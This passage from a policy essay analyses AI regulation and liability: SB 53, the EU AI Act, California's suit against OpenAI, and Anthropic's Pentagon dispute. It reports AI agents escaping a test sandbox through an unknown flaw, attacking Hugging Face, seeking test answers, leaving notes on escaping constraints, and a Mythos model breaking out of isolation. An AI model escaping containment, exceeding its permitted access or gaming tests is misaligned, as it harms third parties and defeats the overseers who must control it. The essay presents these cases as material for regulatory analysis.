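A departure should change a supervisor's mind most when the departing employee makes a specific claim that can be checked against records. Among the AI cases, Leike's complaint about computing power is the closest to such a claim. If OpenAI's records showed that his team had received far less than the share it was promised, the supervisor should trust the company's other promises less. Leike's motives for leaving would hardly matter, because the records would be the main evidence.

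The job a departing employee held matters almost as much. Robinson's opinion of how carefully OpenAI prepared its releases deserves more weight than Coxon's opinion of Anthropic, because Robinson's team documented those releases for years. His account also fits other evidence, including the monitoring gaps that METR and Redwood found at OpenAI. When an insider's account and an independent test both indicate the same weakness, a supervisor should act on it even if neither would be convincing alone.

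A supervisor should also look at what happens to a safety leader's job after they leave. If the company promptly appoints someone equally able to delay a launch, the departure may be ordinary turnover. If it appoints someone with less experience or breaks up the team, as OpenAI did with Superalignment, it may have lost a safeguard, whatever the person's reasons for leaving. The supervisor can check this without deciding who was right in any dispute behind the departure.

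General warnings about AI should have much less effect on a supervisor's view of one company. If supervisors marked a developer down every time an employee resigned out of concern for humanity's future, developers would have a reason to hire safety staff who worry less. Supervisors would do better to interview every senior safety employee privately soon after they leave, including those who say nothing in public. That would reduce the bias towards dissatisfied employees and let supervisors hear from people like Sharma and Moore before deciding what to investigate.

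## Whether AI developers can expect fair judgment from governments

Supervisors who interview departing safety staff will hear things that developers would rather keep private. A developer has more reason to accept this if it expects the government to distinguish a reasonable decision that went badly from a careless one. British banks had little more than the FSA's policy statements to assure them of that. AI developers have some statutory protection, but California sued OpenAI in November 2026 under older laws that lack it.

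### What SB 53 punishes and what it excuses

A large developer can owe a penalty under SB 53 for failing to publish or send a required document, report a critical safety incident or follow its own framework, and for making a materially false or misleading statement. The law firm ZwillGen explains that the ban on false statements covers catastrophic risks, how the developer manages them, and whether it complies with its framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million. That is less than 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company these duties cover.

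The ban, according to the statute's text in AGORA, does not apply to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a developer announces that its tests indicate a low risk of losing control of a model, and then loses control of it. The announcement was lawful if the developer believed it and had decent evidence at the time. A developer that believed it without testing anything would fail the reasonableness condition. This exception is close to the due diligence defence that Black and colleagues wanted for British firms.

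But SB 53 makes this exception only for statements, not for a developer that breaks its framework by honestly misreading it. Fortune (2026) reported that when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, the company replied that proxy tests had found no long-range autonomy and that its internal experts had confirmed this. Records of those judgments would help OpenAI show that its public statements were honest. If a court read the framework as the critics do, the records would help much less, though they might lower the penalty.

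This is less harsh than it sounds, because a developer can rewrite its framework. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that OpenAI had neither admitted departing from its plan nor updated it before the release. The severity test is a bigger worry for developers, since the same breach will look more severe once it has harmed someone.

SB 53 treats whistleblowers more generously. It protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the developer is breaking the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, even if the danger turns out not to exist. But it covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and only if they report to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone with suitable authority inside the company. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining,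 would probably not have qualified. The clause also does not cover sharing information with an outside safety organisation, which is what OpenAI's three dismissed researchers allegedly did.

New York's RAISE Act sets a higher maximum penalty of $3 million for repeat violations and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also creates an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator, whose staff are at least likely to have experience supervising firms. Illinois has adopted a similar framework, which Ziosi and colleagues describe as inspired by SB 53.

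### The European Commission's year of good faith

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet them. In its guidance on the code, the European Commission promised that for the first year it would not treat signatories as having broken the code just because they had not yet carried out every commitment. It would presume they were acting in good faith and help them comply. This promise was easy to keep because the Commission could not fine these developers until the year was over.

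Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from AI developers, evaluate their models itself, and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

Because the fines are so large, the safeguards matter more in the EU than in California. The Commission has to show that a breach was intentional or negligent, and it must hear the developer before imposing a fine. It must take commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount, and the EU's Court of Justice can reduce or cancel the fine. But students and judges in the experiments showed hindsight bias when they assessed negligence, and the judges who hear an appeal will also know the outcome.

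### What California takes on trust

California's approach is called "trust but verify", a name taken from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The Carnegie report of November 2026 is a guide to putting it into practice. Ziosi and colleagues begin with the dilemma that a government that acts too early may entrench bad policies, while one that waits may expose the public to serious risks. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence in the meantime. The state leaves safety practices to the companies because they hold much of the expertise, and it should then check their claims.

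California receives a lot of documentation under SB 53. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that developers must publish a report before deploying a frontier model, and that both developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers may redact their frameworks to protect trade secrets and security. But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group was arguing against adopting SB 53 nationally, but its description of the law seems right.

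Ziosi and colleagues list choices that California still has to make, including which companies the policy should cover, how detailed a framework has to be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. The level of detail matters most to a developer worried about fair treatment, because the state may later decide that a short framework was inadequate, while a long one gives the attorney general more promises to enforce.

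People who understand these choices are moving between government and AI developers. Of the Carnegie report's contributors, Michael Chen now works at the Office of Emergency Services, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar at Anthropic and Dean Ball at OpenAI. These moves could help each side understand the other, but critics of close regulation expect regulatory capture to begin this way.

### California's case against OpenAI

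Attorney General Rob Bonta based his suit over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents on two general laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, and to impose a penalty of $2,500 per violation on each of two OpenAI entities.

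In the complaint, the California Attorney General calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He argues that OpenAI knew its models could carry out cyberattacks and behave deceptively, deliberately removed their safeguards for testing, and ran the tests in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also accuses the company of missing or ignoring signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) also reports an allegation that OpenAI did not run the continuous monitoring that its own Preparedness Framework called for.

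OpenAI's fullest reply appears in Smalley (2026), *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. A spokesperson said the company had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI also said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI". In this reply, OpenAI defends what it did after the attack but hardly addresses what it should have known before.

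As with the mis-sold pensions, the way to check for hindsight is to ask whether someone could have made each criticism beforehand.

| Allegation | Could a critic have made it beforehand? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew could hack | Yes, because OpenAI chose to do so |
| The testing environment was flawed | Only partly, because the models used an unknown flaw |
| OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped | Yes, in the preceding weeks |
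| OpenAI did not run the monitoring it had promised | Yes |
| OpenAI misled the public about how strictly it controlled its tests | Yes, if its statements were already false |
| The attack was "entirely foreseeable" | In general terms, but not in detail |

The claim about foreseeability is the hardest to judge. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models' isolated environment had one link to the outside, a service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service. OpenAI could not have predicted the flaw, or that the models would look for the answers to their test at Hugging Face.

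But OpenAI could have predicted this kind of accident. An early version of Anthropic's Mythos model had already broken out of an isolated system when a researcher challenged it to, then gone further than the challenge required. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED that one of the topics they had worked on at the company was models hacking through their own infrastructure. Negligence law usually asks whether a defendant could foresee the general kind of harm, so Bonta may not need to show that the accident was entirely foreseeable.

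Removing the safeguards was not careless in itself. A developer cannot measure how well a model hacks if filters stop it, and a safety framework depends on such measurements. The fault, if there was one, was removing them without reliable containment or monitoring.

The Hand formula helps separate these two precautions. OpenAI says its later security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Before the attack, a sensible company might have thought complete isolation too expensive, but following up a sign that agents had already reached the internet would have cost far less. Under the formula, if an investigation costs $100,000 and an escape could do $10 million of damage, it is worth investigating whenever the chance of that damage is above 1 per cent.

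A court would still need to know how many similar signs OpenAI's staff saw. Ignoring one of five that month was bad judgment, but if there were 5,000, the one that mattered may stand out only in hindsight. In a letter to OpenAI dated 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other attorneys general cited press reports that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from many simultaneous tests. That would make a missed sign more understandable. But running more tests than staff can monitor is itself a decision, and a critic could have objected to it before anything went wrong.

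The same letter listed two other red flags. One agent had left notes on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints, and monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests. These would be good evidence of carelessness if managers knew about them before July. The attorneys general did not yet know whether managers had, because they wrote the letter 13 days after OpenAI admitted its role and relied on public reports. They still described "unprecedented and alarming misconduct" and told OpenAI to stop its advanced hacking tests until it could show it could run them safely. A temporary halt was a reasonable request after such an accident, but if it lasted, the state would know less about what these models can do.

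Bonta also cites OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade, to show that the company understood the danger. The warnings are fair evidence of what OpenAI knew, but citing them uses the company's candour against it, much as the bakery's lawyer could use the city's memo in the drawbridge experiment.

On balance, most of the complaint does not depend on hindsight. Bonta still has to prove the allegations about missed signs, monitoring and public assurances, but the conduct they describe would have been a failure even if Hugging Face had never noticed an intruder.

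### When a state sues under general law

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack to California. According to KQED, the law requires reports only of incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. A developer could therefore have met every reporting duty in SB 53 and still faced this lawsuit. Similarly, in a case about payment protection insurance, a judge held that following the detailed rules did not excuse British banks from the Principles.

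SB 53's good-faith exception does not apply under the Unfair Competition Law either. California courts applying that law ask whether a statement was likely to deceive the public, and the state need not prove that the company intended to deceive. An honest and reasonable assurance about safety could be lawful under SB 53 and still expose a company to liability under the older law.

The size of the penalty is also hard to predict because it depends on what a court counts as a violation. By the state's count, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the 80 or more losses of control it admitted to Bonta's office. If each of 80 incidents is one violation, the maximum is $400,000, at $2,500 per violation for each of the two OpenAI entities. If each of the 17,000 actions the agents took against Hugging Face is a violation, the maximum is $85 million. A court might instead count the customers who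 read a misleading statement.

A few days before Bonta sued, four nonprofits used the same law to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, filing Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). This weakens OpenAI's objection that it was singled out, though only OpenAI faces the state's own suit. Bonta could reply that the attack on Hugging Face was the most serious known case and that a prosecutor has to start somewhere. That is a fair answer if he goes on to examine the other companies, including any that have disclosed less.

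A good argument for keeping general law available is that if a developer's own framework were the only standard, a company with an undemanding framework could harm strangers and owe them nothing. Most businesses already face the uncertainty of general law, and courts have sometimes limited it. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held three companies liable for a public nuisance because they or their predecessors had promoted lead paint for use inside homes decades earlier. The state had to prove that the companies knew of the danger when they promoted the paint. If a court requires the same of Bonta, OpenAI will have substantial protection against being judged in hindsight.

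Litigation also changes how regulators and firms share information. California Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on 30 September and sued 47 days later. He says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. Bonta may have concluded that OpenAI was hiding something, and OpenAI's lawyers that anything they handed over would end up in a complaint. Each could be responding sensibly to the other, like the defensive regulator and firm in the earlier game.

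### Anthropic and the Pentagon

California is accusing OpenAI of causing harm, but Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense began with a disagreement over terms. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

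Courts have reached different conclusions about the US government's designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold another, which the Pentagon had made under a different law. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

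The government has a serious argument that an army needs tools it can rely on, and that a supplier that can change a model and objects to some military uses might interfere at a bad moment. The appeals court majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The government, like any customer, may also refuse a supplier's conditions and buy elsewhere.

Anthropic argues that the government did more than choose another supplier. A company that can't agree on terms can expect to lose the contract, but a formal finding that it is a security risk can also drive away other customers. The majority's reasoning is also a problem for safety policy, because every developer can influence its own models, and a safety regulator would want it to keep that ability so that it can correct a dangerous one.

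The two rulings concern different laws, so they do not strictly contradict each other, but the outcome is still discouraging for developers. Anthropic persuaded one court that the government had punished it for speaking, yet months later it remained under a designation. This is only one dispute, and it involved Pentagon procurement officials rather than safety regulators. But a company deciding whether to tell a federal agency something unwelcome will probably not distinguish very carefully between the two kinds of official.

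### Why a developer might ask for firmer rules

On 21 August 2026, a month after admitting its role in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. It wanted the law to make developers monitor new models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI described its support for the law as part of an effort to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry".

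A less flattering explanation is that the new duties could form a "moat" against smaller competitors. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, suggested this to Quiroz-Gutierrez, though he thought the duties might also be necessary. OpenAI had warned Newsom in 2025 that early-stage companies often could not absorb such costs. But SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so the new duties would keep out few start-ups unless the state lowered that threshold.

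OpenAI was also asking for a duty that it had only recently begun to meet, given the monitoring gaps that METR and Redwood found. A company that has just paid for a safeguard has an interest in making its rivals pay for it too. The public may still benefit, since the rivals' models can also escape.

A developer might want firm rules even if it had no rivals, because it doubts that officials will use discretion fairly. Suppose a monitoring rule would cost it 6 a year and protect it from penalties if it complied. Under a broad duty it would spend only 2 on precautions, but would face a 5 per cent chance of an incident and a penalty of 200 if the state then found it at fault. If h is the chance of that finding after an incident, the broad duty costs

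2 + 0.05 × 200 × h = 2 + 10h.

The developer prefers the rule when h is above 0.4. If it also gains 2 because the rule burdens its competitors, the threshold falls to 0.2. A request for regulation can therefore come from distrust of regulators, a wish to hold back competitors, or concern about safety, and outsiders cannot tell which from the request alone.

The calculation assumes that following the rule protects the developer, but OpenAI's proposal might not have provided that protection. Bonta could still have sued a company that monitored its models exactly as the law required, because the Unfair Competition Law would still apply. To assure developers that compliance would protect them, California would have to limit their liability for incidents that occur despite monitoring checked by an outside inspector. The limit could exclude developers that mislead the public about their tests or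 ignore what their monitors find.
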